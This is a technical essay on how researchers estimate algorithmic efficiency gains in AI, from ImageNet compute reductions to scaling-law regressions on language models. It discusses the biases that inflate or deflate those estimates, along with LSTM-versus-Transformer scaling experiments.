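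The same researcher acknowledged two further simplifications. The formula allows accuracy to reach 100 percent with unlimited compute and data, although 1 to 2 percent of ImageNet's labels seem to be wrong. It also treats better methods and more compute as substitutes. The researcher could not test this assumption because few developers had combined old methods with very large amounts of compute, or new methods with very little. These problems are minor when describing the past decade, but they make the model unreliable for predicting unusual training runs. Researchers later applied a similar approach to language models and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months.

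The fitted model also provides estimates of how much methods, compute and data each contributed to higher accuracy. These estimates depend on which factor changes first, so Erdil and Besiroglu averaged over every possible order. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* summarizes the result as roughly 45 percent from compute, 45 percent from better methods and 10 percent from data. The shares vary widely between pairs of models. Better methods account for 71 percent of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, but only 25 percent of the improvement from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, a later model.

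### Does one test say anything about AI in general?

One critic compared the 44-fold reduction to compressing the same image with a different program every year. Smaller files would not show that software in general is improving at the same rate, especially if better compressors already existed at the start. On this view, Hernandez and Brown measured progress on one narrow task from a weak starting point.

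They agreed that they had too few tasks to establish a general rate, but the other comparisons they could find showed faster progress. In translation from English to French, a Transformer matched a three-year-old system with 61 times less compute. About a year after its predecessor, DeepMind's AlphaZero reached the same level at Go with 8 times less compute. These tasks are not a random sample, because researchers had invested heavily in all of them and people already agreed that progress had been rapid. The Go results also came from a single research group over a short period.

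A better reply is that Hernandez and Brown attributed much of the improvement to techniques that are not specific to photographs. These include residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network, and batch normalization, which keeps the values inside the network in a stable range. Batch normalization alone had reduced the compute needed to match one earlier classifier by a factor of 14. Such techniques can be used for other tasks, unlike a compressor tuned to a single file.

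Some of the progress on ImageNet was probably specific to the test. In the comments on *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a researcher cited experiments in which training models to resist deliberately misleading images lowered their accuracy on ImageNet but made them adapt better to other tasks. Developers who optimized for the ImageNet score would have rejected that method. They could also test an idea on the benchmark and see the result immediately, which is not possible for a vague goal such as general intelligence.

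Starting the count at AlexNet also leaves out the advance AlexNet itself made, which was to reach an accuracy no earlier system had achieved. Hernandez and Brown thought such breakthroughs were usually a larger part of progress than the reductions in compute that followed. They guessed that scaling up DQN, an early game-playing program, to the level of AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used. Nobody has run that experiment, so the size of the omission is unknown. The 44-fold figure is good evidence about the compute needed to match AlexNet, but much weaker evidence about a general rate of progress.

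### Looking backward and looking forward

Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute new methods save when they match an old model, which can be called the backward gain. Anson Ho's *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* distinguishes this from the extra compute that old methods would need to match a new model, which can be called the forward gain.

Picture a graph with training compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis and performance on the vertical axis. Each method has a rising line, and Epoch AI represents a better method as a shift of the line to the left, since it reaches any given score with less compute. Suppose an old model used 10¹⁸ FLOP and scored 20, and each tenfold increase in compute would have added 10 points. A new method can score 20 with 10¹⁷ FLOP, and a developer uses it to train a model with 10¹⁹ FLOP. The comparison depends on whether the new line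 has the same slope:

| | Parallel lines | Steeper new line |
|---|---|---|
| Points the new method gains per tenfold increase | 10 | 15 |
| New model's score, with 10¹⁹ FLOP | 40 | 50 |
| Compute the new method needs to score 20 | 10¹⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁷ FLOP |
| Backward gain | 10 | 10 |
| Compute the old method needs to match the new model | 10²⁰ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP |
| Forward gain | 10 | 100 |

If the lines are parallel, the horizontal distance between them is the same at every score, so both definitions give a gain of 10. If the new line is steeper, the distance grows with the score, and the forward gain is ten times the backward gain. If the models were four years apart, efficiency would have improved by a factor of 1.8 a year under the backward definition and 3.2 a year under the forward one. If the old method could never score above 45, the forward gain would be infinite, while the backward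 gain would still be 10.

Choosing a definition therefore means choosing a threshold. The backward gain uses the old model's score as the threshold, and the forward gain uses the new model's. Similarly, the growth of the country that produced computers and meals depended on whether an economist used old prices or new ones.

A backward gain can be less than 1. In Hernandez and Brown's data, a 2014 design called VGG-11 needed 38 percent more compute than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy, a backward gain of about 0.7. But when they trained VGG-11 fully, it scored 86.8 percent, almost eight points higher than AlexNet.

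The backward gain is much easier to measure, because a researcher only has to train a new method until it reaches an old, fairly low score. Measuring the forward gain may require training an outdated method with far more compute than anyone would pay for, so researchers usually have to extend a scaling law beyond the data. However, the backward gain measures how quickly an existing ability becomes affordable to smaller developers, while the forward gain measures the contribution of better methods to the newest models.

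Hernandez and Brown estimated that effective compute for the largest training runs grew 7.5 million times between 2012 and 2018, by multiplying a 300,000-fold increase in training compute by the 25-fold gain of ShuffleNet v2. They defined effective compute by how far someone would have had to scale up 2012 methods to match the models of 2018, which requires a forward gain. But the 25-fold gain was a backward gain, measured at AlexNet's level, and they warned that it was probably too low for this purpose.

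In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published a well-known forecast of when AI might match human abilities, with a central estimate around 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) quotes her as saying that algorithmic progress was the part she had studied least. She relied mainly on the 16-month halving time but lengthened it, reasoning that researchers improve faster on a narrow test they can optimize directly. Her model ended up with an efficiency gain of about 1.3 times a year, while Astral Codex Ten puts the actual gain at 3.0 times. Over ten years, those rates compound to factors of about 14 and 59,000.

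Astral Codex Ten attributes the error to AlexNet being an easier target than frontier AI. That is plausible, but Cotra's adjustment also contributed. Without it, her rate would have been 1.7 times a year, closing about a third of the gap on a logarithmic scale. The rest could come from the threshold, the difference between images and language, or errors in the figure of 3.0, which is an uncertain estimate from language models.

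## Estimating efficiency gains from records of language models

Researchers have mostly estimated efficiency gains in language models from records of models that developers had already trained, instead of retraining old designs as Hernandez and Brown did. Each record must include a release date, a measure of performance and an estimate of training compute. Researchers can get a yearly rate from these records by fitting a formula that relates performance to compute and time. They can also find the least training compute that any model had used to reach a given score by each date, and measure how fast that minimum falls. The best-known study using the first method found a gain of about 2.7 times a year, while one using the second found 16 or 60 times a year.

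### A formula fitted to 231 models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023. For 231 of them, they had the size, the amount of training data, the publication date and the perplexity on one of three standard texts. They fitted a scaling law in which both parameters and data become more effective every year:

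*L* = *A* ÷ (*N* × e^(*pt*))^α + *B* ÷ (*D* × e^(*qt*))^β

Here *L* is loss, *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens and *t* is time in years. The constants *p* and *q* are the rates at which researchers learned to use parameters and data more efficiently. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so effective compute grows at the rate *p* + *q* even if nobody uses a larger model or more data. Ho and colleagues left out the irreducible loss because they could not determine it from their data and including it hardly changed the result.

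"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95 percent interval 4.5 to 14.3), an efficiency gain of 2.7 times a year (1.8 to 6.3). The paper also compares about 90 versions of the formula by testing how well each predicted the loss of models left out of the fit. Pooling the ten best versions gave a similar halving time of 7.8 months, but a much wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months, which corresponds to a yearly gain of between 1.6 and 256 times.

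Like Erdil and Besiroglu's model of image classifiers, this one needs no pass mark but depends on the assumed formula. It also needs a lot of data, as *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* points out. Developers adopted better methods and larger budgets in the same years, so the data provide limited evidence for separating their effects. Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 implies a total efficiency gain of about 22,000 times. Ho and colleagues observed no gain as large as 10,000 times in their data, although few early researchers had trained models large enough to reveal one.

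### Following the cheapest model

Aaron Scher used the second method in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI.) Scher took training compute from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and proceeded as follows:

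1. Choose a score, and list the models that reached it in order of release.
2. Keep each model that used less training compute than every earlier model on the list.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of those models' compute against their release dates.

The slope gives the yearly fall in the compute needed for that score. Scher repeated this for 12 scores, using models from 2023 to 2025. Six of the results were:

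| Score | Models on the line | Period | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | March 2023 to August 2025 | 16 times |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 8.6 times |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210 times |
| 40 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 16 times |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000 times |
| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2.1 times |

The median of all 12 slopes corresponds to a 16-fold efficiency gain per year. Scher also calculated a weighted mean, giving more weight to scores with better data, and got 57-fold, which the title rounds to 60. The difference is largely due to one row, the score of 45. Without it, the weighted mean would be 25-fold, while the median would stay at 16-fold. The averaging method matters even more. An unweighted mean of the logarithmic slopes gives 30-fold, but a mean of the yearly factors themselves would give about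 2,500-fold.

The line for a score of 45 starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same score with much less compute. The gap arose because xAI had used more compute than the best available methods required, not because anyone discovered a far better training method that week. Leaving out Grok 3, or any other single model, does not solve the problem, because the slope stays above 3,000 times a year.

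*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives an even more extreme example. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly one fifth of the training compute. If training compute kept falling fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. This result would be absurd even if both compute estimates were accurate, because it treats a difference between two companies as a month of progress.

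Comparing two models from the same developer avoids part of this problem. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-72B with about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. About seven and a half months later, it released Qwen3-30B-A3B, which scored higher and took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train. That is an elevenfold reduction in training compute, equivalent to a 47-fold reduction per year. But the newer model reasons at length before answering, and it produced about 60 million tokens on the tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older one. Some of the apparent reduction therefore came from shifting computation from training to use.

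Scher calls the result catch-up progress. It is a backward gain, and later developers may achieve it partly by training on the earlier model's outputs. After also considering other studies, Scher estimated a 20-fold gain per year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

### Six answers from one dataset

Even researchers using the same data can get very different rates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* first combines 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, then relates capability to compute:

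capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

The constant *k* is the return to compute, and *b* represents the quality of a model's methods and data. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δ*b*/*k*). This factor is very sensitive to *k*. If Δ*b* is 0.3, lowering *k* from 0.20 to 0.12 raises the factor from about 4.5 to about 12.

The study's main estimate takes *k* from 12 models in three of Meta's Llama families, since the models within a family differ mostly in size. Its alternatives use other sources for *k*, or follow the models with the highest *b* at each date instead of the most capable ones:

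| Method | Yearly efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| *k* from all models, following the most capable | 2.7 |
| *k* from all models, following the most efficient | 3.5 |
| *k* from Llama families, following the most capable | 6 |
| *k* from Llama families, following the most efficient | 9 |
| Cheapest model in each band of capability, median | 10 |
| One regression on compute and release date | 20 |

The first two estimates are probably too low. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so fitting one line through all of them attributes some of the improvement from methods to compute. This makes *k* too large and the estimated efficiency gain too small. The last method controls for release date, but its *k* is only about 0.12, and a low *k* makes the efficiency gain look large. The Llama estimates avoid the first problem but rely on very few models. The Llama 3.1 family alone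 implies an efficiency gain of about 20 times a year, while Llama 2 implies 4 times a year.

### Ho's comparison

Anson Ho, who worked on both the 2024 study and the Rosetta Stone study, compared the available estimates for Epoch AI in February 2026. The comparison also includes a forecast by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker (2025) of how AI progress would respond to slower growth in compute.

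| Estimate | Central yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3 | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3 | 2 to 40 (95%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6 | 2 to 50 (95%, across model families) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, cheapest models | 10 | 2 to 400 (all bands) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, one regression | 20 | 7 to 40 (95%) |
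| Scher's own estimate | 20 | 2 to 200 (80%) |
| Ho's own guess | 10 | 2 to 50 (80%) |

The interval for the 2024 study is wider than the published one because Epoch AI recalculated it with updated data. Ho said the error bars run from 1.1 to 300, although one range in the table reaches 400. All the studies mainly reflect pretraining, since developers publish little about the compute they use for later training. Ho's own guess of 10 is for all training compute, and Ho said it might change from day to day.

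Ho nevertheless thought there was a decent case for saying that efficiency improves "several times per year". Different methods had all shown rapid progress, as had results for image classifiers and informal figures from AI companies. Ho also cited a direct comparison between two OpenAI models. gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored much higher on MMLU. Using the relationship between compute and MMLU scores in other GPT models, Ho's team had calculated a 2- to 5-fold efficiency gain per year.

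The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the studies use Epoch AI's compute estimates and similar benchmarks. An error in those sources would affect all the studies that use them. Errors in compute matter less for the comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, because those models are about five years apart, while the 30,000-fold result came from a gap of one week. But the comparison depends on a single test that later developers had reason to prepare for.

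### How errors in compute inflate the gain

Random errors in compute estimates mostly cancel when researchers measure the trend in compute, but not when they use a regression to explain performance by compute. The errors then make compute look less useful than it is, so researchers overestimate the gains from better methods.

The size of the bias follows from the standard theory of errors in explanatory variables. Let *c* be the base-10 logarithm of a model's true training compute and *t* its release date in years. Suppose that:

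performance = β × (*c* + *rt*) + random variation

*c* = starting level + *gt* + *v*

recorded compute = *c* + *e*

Here *r* is the true yearly gain in efficiency and *g* is the yearly growth in compute, both in orders of magnitude. The term *v* is a model's distance from the compute trend, with variance *s*². The term *e* is the recording error, with variance σ². A researcher regresses performance on recorded compute and date, then divides the date coefficient by the compute coefficient to estimate *r*. The calculation has three steps:

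1. Because the regression controls for date, it learns the effect of compute from differences between models of the same date. Those differences are *v* + *e*, but only *v* affects performance. The estimated effect of compute is therefore β × *s*² ÷ (*s*² + σ²), which is too small.
2. Performance really rises by β(*r* + *g*) a year. The regression credits compute with *g* times its underestimated effect and assigns the rest to the passage of time.
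3. Dividing that remainder by the underestimated effect of compute gives:

estimated *r* = *r*(1 + σ²/*s*²) + *g*(σ²/*s*²)

Suppose that *r* is 0.5 (3.2 times a year), *g* is 0.6 (4 times a year), *s* is 1 and σ is 0.48. Then σ²/*s*² is 0.23, and the estimate is 0.5 × 1.23 + 0.6 × 0.23 = 0.75, or 5.7 times a year, when the true gain is 3.2 times a year. Collecting more models of the same kind would make the researcher more confident in this wrong estimate.

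The bias depends on the error relative to the spread of compute among models of the same date. For the same true gain of 3.2, a large sample would give these estimates:

| Typical recording error (σ) | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 1 | *s* = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (factor of 2) | 7.9 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| 0.48 (factor of 3) | 33 | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| 0.6 (factor of 4) | 121 | 7.9 | 4.2 |

Epoch AI found a spread of about 1.8 among notable models, and at that spread the bias is modest. But a sample of only the leading models will have a much narrower spread, and if those models are commercial ones whose compute outsiders have to guess, the errors will also be larger. A sample limited to leading models can therefore severely overstate progress, even if each compute estimate seems reasonable.

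The formula assumes that performance rises linearly with log compute and with time. It also assumes that the sample is large and that recording errors are unrelated to true compute, release date and performance. The assumption that errors are unrelated to performance fails for models whose compute Epoch AI inferred from their benchmark scores, because this method overestimates the compute of unusually efficient models.

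If someone knows σ, they can reverse the calculation. Applying the same σ, *s* and *g* to the Rosetta Stone regression would reduce its estimate of 20 times a year to about 9, but this is only an illustration because nobody has measured the errors in that dataset. The bias is probably smaller for the 2024 study, because Ho and colleagues took most of their model and dataset sizes from published papers.

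### Differences between developers

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) raises a related problem with the 2024 study that even perfect compute records would not remove. The fitted formula treats efficiency as depending only on the date, so it assumes that Anthropic, xAI and a university laboratory all have equally good methods in a given year. In practice, the quality of methods differs between developers, who choose how much compute to use after learning from smaller experiments how good their methods are.

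The direction of the bias depends on who uses the most compute:

- If developers with better methods use more compute, the regression credits compute with some of the benefit of those methods. It then underestimates efficiency progress.
- If developers with better methods use less compute, the regression underestimates the value of compute and overestimates efficiency progress.

A company with excellent engineers may also have the largest budget. But a more efficient method may let a company match or beat its rivals while spending less, as OpenAI perhaps did when GPT-5 matched Grok 4.

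Whitfill's bias formula can be written in the notation used above:

estimated *r* = *r* − (*r* + *g*) × κ ÷ (*s*² + κ)

κ is the covariance between a model's compute and its developer's efficiency, after removing the trend in both. Suppose developers' efficiency typically differs from the average by a factor of 2.5, or 0.4 orders of magnitude, and *s* is 1. If the correlation between efficiency and compute is 0.5, κ is 0.2 and a true efficiency gain of 3.2 times a year appears to be 2.1 times. If the correlation is −0.5, the gain appears to be 6.0 times. Errors in recorded compute are a special case, because a model with overstated compute looks like a large model from an inefficient developer.

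Whitfill also ran simulations using the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study. When the true rate of progress was 45 percent a year, the estimated rate was 16.5 percent with a correlation of 0.5 and 93 percent with a correlation of −0.5. Whitfill warned against taking the exact numbers too seriously, because they depend on how much developers differ.

One comparison suggested a much larger bias. The 2024 study estimated the exponent β for training data at about 0.04, but in controlled experiments, where developers' choices can't interfere, it was about 0.37. The rate of progress is calculated by dividing by β, so Whitfill calculated that the study might overstate the rate by a factor of nine. At a ninth of the estimated rate, the halving time would be more than six years, equivalent to a gain of only 1.1 times a year.

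That calculation is weak, as Whitfill acknowledged, because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. One is the missing irreducible loss term. If much of a model's loss is irreducible, a formula without that term will make total loss appear to respond less to additional data, which lowers β. Loss will also appear to respond less to better methods, which lowers the time coefficient, so the ratio of the two may change very little. Whitfill's general argument does not depend on the ninefold figure, and Ho called the argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Whitfill also found a bug in the 2024 study's code, but correcting it barely changed the results.

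### Adding developers to the regression

One response is to estimate each developer's efficiency separately. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this with 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They explained scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, with this regression:

ln(*y* ÷ (1 − *y*)) = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

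The left side is the log-odds of a score *y*, which keeps predictions between 0 and 100 percent. Dividing any effect by β converts it to orders of magnitude of compute. For example, the effect for models from the last of three periods was 0.692, and β was 0.789, so the shared efficiency gain was a factor of 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5. The midpoints of the first and last periods are about 1.6 years apart, so efficiency grew by a factor of roughly 3.4 per year.

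Differences between developers were larger than the shared gain. Microsoft needed about one sixtieth as much compute as small developers to reach the same score, while DeepSeek needed a little less than half as much as small developers. These differences include the effects of better data and the use of other models as teachers, so they do not necessarily reflect better algorithms. Models from the same developer also varied greatly. After accounting for date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

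This confirms Whitfill's premise that efficiency varies within a given year. It provides less evidence about the direction of the bias. Developers of larger models tended to be less efficient, which would make a regression without developer effects overstate progress, but the relationship was not statistically significant. Developer effects also can't correct for differences between models from the same company, or for a company whose methods improve faster than other companies' methods.

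The estimate of shared progress still depends heavily on the sample. Mertens and colleagues published coefficients for four samples, which imply these gains from the first period to the last:

| Sample | Models | Effect of ten times more compute on log-odds | Shared efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 809 | 0.79 | 7.5 times |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.89 | 2.2 times |
| Major developers, smaller models | 61 | 1.10 | 1.7 times |
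| Major developers, larger models | 61 | 0.47 | 51 times |

The gains in the second and third rows are not statistically distinguishable from no progress. The 51-fold gain comes partly from dividing by a low estimate of the return to compute. Large models may really have lower returns, but errors in recorded compute could also produce a low estimate, because this sample of large models has a narrower spread in compute and includes many of the models whose compute is least certain.

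The timing of the shared gain is also odd. In the full sample, all of it appeared between the first period and the second, which ended in June 2024. Models from the third period were no more efficient than those from the second. Converting the 7.5-fold gain to a yearly rate and extrapolating it would therefore assume steady progress, which the data do not show.

Mertens and colleagues concluded that compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. For large commercial models they relied on outside estimates, including about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5. That is eight times the figure Epoch AI gives for Grok 4, the largest training run it has identified. If GPT-4.5 had used the same compute as Grok 4, the ratio of its compute to that of Llama 2 70B, the best model from the first period, would fall from about 5,000 to 630. With the same coefficient, compute would still account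 for 2.2 points of the 2.5-point rise in log-odds between the two models. The conclusion about the frontier therefore seems fairly robust to this error, unlike the rate of shared progress.

### Choosing the cheapest or the best

Like Scher, Mertens and colleagues tracked the model that reached a fixed score with the least compute. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15 percent on MMLU-Pro, after adjusting for random guessing, fell by a factor of 50. Including small developers raised the factor to about 8,000. In the comparison of major developers, the first model came from Google and the last from NVIDIA. About half of the improvement came from NVIDIA being a more efficient developer and the other half from progress that all developers shared, so a line through the lowest-compute models combines both effects.

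Choosing the model with the lowest recorded compute also favors models whose compute was underestimated. Suppose ten models reach a score with the same true compute, and each recorded value has a random error with a σ of 0.48 orders of magnitude. The lowest recorded value will on average be 0.74 orders of magnitude too low, a factor of 5.5. As developers release more models, the recorded minimum will keep falling even if nobody has made any progress. An early version of Scher's analysis estimated an efficiency gain of about 200 times a year because a few models had wrong compute entries, which Scher then corrected by hand.

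Missing models can distort the start of the line. OpenAI's o1 may have reached Grok 3's score earlier and with less compute, but Scher could not include it because it had no usable compute estimate. If the line had started with o1, it would have begun lower and fallen less steeply. A regression on all models is less sensitive to such gaps, but it includes many small models whose developers never tried to reach the frontier.

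### Training for the test

Developers can also raise a benchmark score by training on similar questions, without making the model better at much else. If newer models get more of this training, they will appear to use compute more efficiently. *Training on the Test Task* (2024) compares language models trained before and after November 2023. The newer models substantially outperformed older ones with the same pretraining compute. The researchers then gave every model the same amount of extra training on the type of task being tested. After that, old and new models followed the same scaling law on MMLU, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

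On that measure, newer models' apparent gain in efficiency disappeared. There may still have been progress, because learning which data to train on can be a real improvement, and the adjustment gives older models the benefit of that knowledge. Whether that knowledge should count as an efficiency gain is the same question of definition that divided the two sides in the debate about GPT-3.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests for this problem by comparing benchmarks that leading developers report with benchmarks they don't. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported ones, which is about two and a half months of progress at the frontier. The difference was not statistically significant, but with the study's average *k* of 0.168, it is equivalent to a factor of two in compute. If the gap had developed over two years, it would have inflated the yearly efficiency gain by a factor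 of 1.4, making a true gain of about 4 times look like 6.

The problem may have worsened since then. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that benchmark test sets have entered the pretraining data of recent models. In one music task, a hidden test checked that four vocal parts stayed within ranges that the instructions did not mention. When researchers prompted Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges. An efficiency estimate based on such scores would partly measure how much of the test the model had memorized.

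### When the exact rate matters

These biases point in different directions, so lowering all the published estimates would not correct them. Recording errors, test-specific training and choosing the cheapest model tend to make progress look too fast, while pooling models without controlling for date makes it look too slow. Differences between developers could bias the estimates either way. Most of the central estimates are consistent with a gain of at least 2 times a year, but the evidence is not much stronger for 10 times than for 3.

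That difference determines the conclusions of some forecasts. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) examines whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating progress without additional chips or human researchers. In the model, efficiency has to grow faster than research effort, which has been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year, and a second condition concerns the share of research tasks that AI can do. Tadepalli combined four estimates to get an efficiency gain of 2.5 times a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. The relevant efficiency is mainly that of running models, so estimates from training are only a partial guide.

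The central estimate is barely above the limit, and the range extends well above and below it. In Tadepalli's simulations, the acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Uncertainty about efficiency affected the results more than all the other inputs combined. Ho's interval of 2 to 50 times a year also includes the limit, so it would not settle the question either.

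## How the choice of reference algorithm changes the rate

The formulas researchers fitted to past language models mostly assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. If newer methods save more in larger runs, some of the measured progress in methods comes from growth in compute. Anson Ho of Epoch AI also doubted the high estimates because OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 have fairly similar designs. The two models came out almost six years apart, so a gain of 10 times a year would make the newer model's methods about a million times as efficient.

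Gundlach and colleagues trained their own models to look for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They traced most of what they could explain to two changes whose benefits grow with compute. As a result, the same series of models can show rapid progress or none at all, depending on the reference algorithm.

### Removing improvements one at a time

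Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute each altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every model could reach.

| Component | Newer version | Older version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization | Before each layer | After each layer | 1.87 |
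| Optimizer, the rule for adjusting parameters | AdamW | SGD | 1.67 |
| Positional encoding, which represents word order | Rotary | Sinusoidal | 1.44 |
| Activation function, which transforms each layer's values | SwiGLU | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Cosine | Inverse square root | Under 1.05 |

No single change doubled efficiency, and together the changes did less than their separate gains suggest. If those gains multiplied, reverting every change except the optimizer would have raised the compute needed by a factor of 3.55, but the measured factor was only 1.33. When the earlier switch from the LSTM, an older design, to the Transformer is included, the product of the gains is 21.7 and the measured gain is 7.9. This second comparison adds little independent evidence, because the 21.7 includes the same 3.55 and is too high by almost the same ratio.

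Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Ford Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than an original Model T because its other parts don't suit the old engine, so the test would exaggerate how much newer engines had contributed. Multiplying separate gains, as the 2024 essay on GPT-3 did, can exaggerate progress in the same way unless each estimate already accounts for the others. The size of the effect is less certain. Curves fitted to models of many sizes give the 1.33 figure, but a comparison of individual training runs gives 2.7, not far below 3.55.

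### Training LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes

Multiplying the measured gain of 7.9 by allowances for mixture of experts (2 times), better data (3 times) and better tokenizers (1.6 times) gives only about 76. The figure of 22,000 is roughly 290 times larger. Gundlach and colleagues therefore tested whether some gains grow with scale.

The LSTM (long short-term memory network) was the standard design for language before the Transformer. It reads text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary of what it has read, whereas a Transformer can refer directly to earlier tokens. The researchers trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million. All the final experiments took three days on eight V100 GPUs.

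They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best results from 10¹⁶ FLOP upward:

| Design | Loss above the floor after *C* FLOP |
|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 × *C*^(−0.093) |
| Transformer with 2017-style components | 74.9 × *C*^(−0.089) |
| LSTM | 39.7 × *C*^(−0.067) |

The two Transformers have similar exponents, and changing the optimizer had little effect on the exponent. The LSTM improves more slowly as compute grows. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4.

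The comparison may understate how well LSTMs can perform, because researchers spent years learning how to scale up Transformers and few have tried to do the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each design and also tested a two-layer LSTM, which did worse than their one-layer version at every size. But they acknowledge that a more extensive search could narrow the gap or even change the exponent.

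### Why the gain grows with compute

The effect of the exponents follows from the definition of compute-equivalent gain. Suppose the older method's loss above the floor is *a* × *C*^(−α), and the newer method's is *a*′ × *C*′^(−α′). The gain is *C* ÷ *C*′ when both methods reach the same loss:

*a* × *C*^(−α) = *a*′ × *C*′^(−α′)

*C*′ = (*a*′/*a*)^(1/α′) × *C*^(α/α′)

gain = *C* ÷ *C*′ = (*a*/*a*′)^(1/α′) × *C*^(1 − α/α′)

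The gain is the same at every scale if the exponents are equal, because the power of *C* is then zero. If the newer method has the larger exponent, the power is positive and the gain grows with compute for as long as both curves hold. For the LSTM and the modern Transformer, the power is 1 − 0.067/0.093, or 0.28, so each tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the gain.

Here *C* is the older method's compute, which makes this a backward gain. Starting from the newer model's compute gives the forward gain:

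gain = (*a*/*a*′)^(1/α) × *C*′^(α′/α − 1)

The power is now 0.39, and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4. The published coefficients give these results:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain if the LSTM uses this much | Gain if the Transformer uses this much |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 7 | 15 |
| 10¹⁸ | 26 | 91 |
| 10²⁰ | 93 | 540 |
| 10²² | 340 | 3,200 |

Only the first row is close to the range of the experiments. The curves cross at about 10¹³ FLOP, and below that the LSTM is the better method according to the formula. That crossing point is also outside the fitted range, but it illustrates how a researcher with a small budget could test a scale-dependent improvement and reject it.

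### Reconstructing the gain from 2012 to 2023

The second scale-dependent change corrected how developers divided compute between model size and data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. Under the later Chinchilla law, model size and data should grow at about the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute this correction saved, assuming that the Chinchilla law is correct and that developers had previously followed Kaplan's rule. Their formula gives an efficiency gain of about 1.1 times at 10¹⁸ FLOP, 3.7 times at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and 18 times at 10²⁴ FLOP.

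That assumption does not fit GPT-3. Kaplan's rule would have given a model with GPT-3's compute about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, and by the formula, rebalancing such a model would reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 11. OpenAI actually used 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, and MosaicML's comparison suggested a factor of about 3. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know which rule many developers followed.

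To reconstruct the total, they combined both changes with the smaller ones. They evaluated the gains at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the training compute that Epoch AI's trend implies for a notable model in 2023:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a Transformer sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and other changes | 2.6 | 12% |
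| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

A total gain of 3,360 over 11 years is 2.1 times a year, while 22,000 over the same period would be about 2.5 times a year. The remaining difference between the totals is a factor of 6.5. Some difference is expected because the reconstruction leaves out better data and tokenizers. The total also applies to a typical notable model, not to the largest ones. At GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same curves would give a gain more than ten times as large.

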